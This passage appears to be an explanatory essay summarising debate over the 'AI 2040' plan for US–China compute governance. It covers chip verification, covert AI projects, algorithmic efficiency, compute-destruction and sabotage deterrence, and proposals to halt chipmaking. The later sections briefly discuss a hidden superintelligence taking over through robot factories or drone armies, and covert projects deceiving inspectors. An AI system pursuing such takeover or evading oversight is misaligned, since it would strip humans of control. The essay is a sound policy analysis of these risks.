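The plan guarantees that nobody will store people's conversations, but only on a small pool of computers, up to 100,000 H100e worldwide. A critic of the AI Futures Project finds this alarming, since the plan expects almost the entire economy to run on AI. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of computers were private. If so, governments could give people more privacy, though inspectors would have fewer chances to catch a covert project that uses legal AI.

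The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that there is no hidden project, because they think inspectors will have reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing private data. They are less sure without these inventions, but still think others would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e. A government deciding whether to sign in 2029 would have to rely partly on tools that did not yet exist.

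### Better algorithms could make small sites dangerous

All these methods work best if AGI needs a lot of chips. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a deal between distrustful states would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous AI on computers a university might own. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, then after ten years about 500 H100e could do the work of 500,000, using less than a megawatt. Steven Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would need very little computing power, which implies that the number of chips needed could fall suddenly.

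A reader of the post on further research makes a similar point. If a human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly as many as one H100, a covert project with 1.5 million H100e would have enough computing power for more than a million human-level minds, provided it knew how to build them. One of the plan's authors replied that sudden improvements of this kind have been rare. People have long tried to design AI that works like a brain, and their failure suggests that it is difficult. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but weaker over a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems could work on the problem.

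A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to restrict what AI researchers can publish or teach, as the United States has done with some military radar technology. Researchers would need security clearances, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. This would slow AI research and keep efficient algorithms away from most small groups. It would also make the risks harder for the public to assess, which is why one of the plan's authors is reluctant to support it.

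Restrictions like these would not stop the US and Chinese governments from cheating. Another commenter pointed out that both would learn about an efficient algorithm through their officials, and either could then run it in secret. The first commenter accepted that this would be very bad news and hoped mainly to delay it. Restricting research might therefore help against companies and smaller states, but a deal between the two governments would still depend on their ability to find hidden chips.

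Regulators may also struggle to slow algorithmic progress. One sceptic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its AI subtly smarter. By the time American officials have understood the paper and called the president, other companies have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. The sceptic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts them more to control physical things like chips and factories.

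### Spare chips, or none at all

If progress comes mainly from adding chips, the world will end up with a huge number of them. Tom Davidson, in the Forethought essay, compares these chips to dry tinder piled up near a fire. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, slightly less than the AI Futures Project's best guess of six. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would once have lasted a year could happen in:

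365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033

365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

A cheater could also use powerful algorithms that the deal had banned, since companies would already have published them. By the late 2030s, a government might be able to run the most dangerous covert project in a data centre that everyone knew about, without any hidden chips. It might have to deceive the inspectors for only a few days.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If either side cheated, both could lose their chips, and the world would return to roughly where it was before the deal.

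Davidson doubts that this threat would work. The other side would have to detect cheating and act within days, before the cheater could copy its new AI to another location. It would also have to be willing to act. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because factories and robots could soon replace them, so the two countries might have to destroy most of their economies.

China would have another reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, and most of these would be American. Davidson calculates that carrying out the threat would raise the American advantage in computing power from about 2:1 to about 10:1. He suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect cheating. This would prevent hesitation but leave no time to correct a false alarm.

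Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would be less to seize if the deal failed, but more progress would leak to covert projects. Companies could reduce the leakage by favouring methods that work only on very large computers. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer. He would start by limiting chips, because it is easier to build more later than to persuade governments to destroy them.

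Some people want to go further and halt frontier AI completely. A draft treaty published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict chipmaking technology at 28 nanometres and below, which would affect many computers besides those that run AI. One supporter of a halt proposes dismantling advanced chip factories and their equipment, and estimates that rebuilding everything would take 10 to 20 years. China's experience suggests this is plausible. It has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine since about 2019, and in 2025 it had a prototype that had not yet made a working chip.

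A halt would remove the spare chips but make hidden ones more valuable. One of AI 2040's authors imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips in 2040. Under the AI 2040 plan, the project would be tiny compared with the legal data centres. After a long halt, it might have the best AI in the world and be a few years from superintelligence.

The supporter of a halt is less worried, arguing that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat. The supporter puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at more than 70%, and adds that a hidden superintelligence would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over, and that others would probably notice if it started building them. Another commenter replies that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat. They would agree on a stricter limit, but each could gain power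 by secretly going a little beyond it.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or attacking its data centres. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, and it does not require rivals to trust each other. In the discussion of AI 2040, Hendrycks complained that the plan's threat to destroy chips was a version of this idea and that the plan should have cited it. One of the plan's authors apologised for the oversight.

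Under AI 2040, the two countries agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable. Deterrence by sabotage could begin without an agreement, which is a considerable advantage if negotiations fail. But it works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, because a state cannot attack a site it cannot find, and a government that believes its project is hidden has little reason to fear sabotage. Hendrycks says that a third of the paper's discussion of this deterrent is about verification.

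A state might not respond in time even to a project it could see. The critic who objected to the plan's surveillance contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which radar stations can detect soon after launch. The United States and Russia each know that the other knows this. With AI, the warning might be a disagreement among experts about whether a system had become dangerous. Leaders could wait too long for certainty, or attack a harmless project because they had misunderstood it.

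The estimates for covert projects have the same weakness, because the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% describes how much China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might still have missing sales records, a strange rise in electricity use and an informant who may be lying. They would then have to decide whether to accuse China, demand an inspection, destroy its data centres or do nothing. According to the critic, AI 2040 has no agreed procedure for settling such disputes, and in one example the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. A co-author replied that even this would be better than no deal, and invited others to suggest something better.
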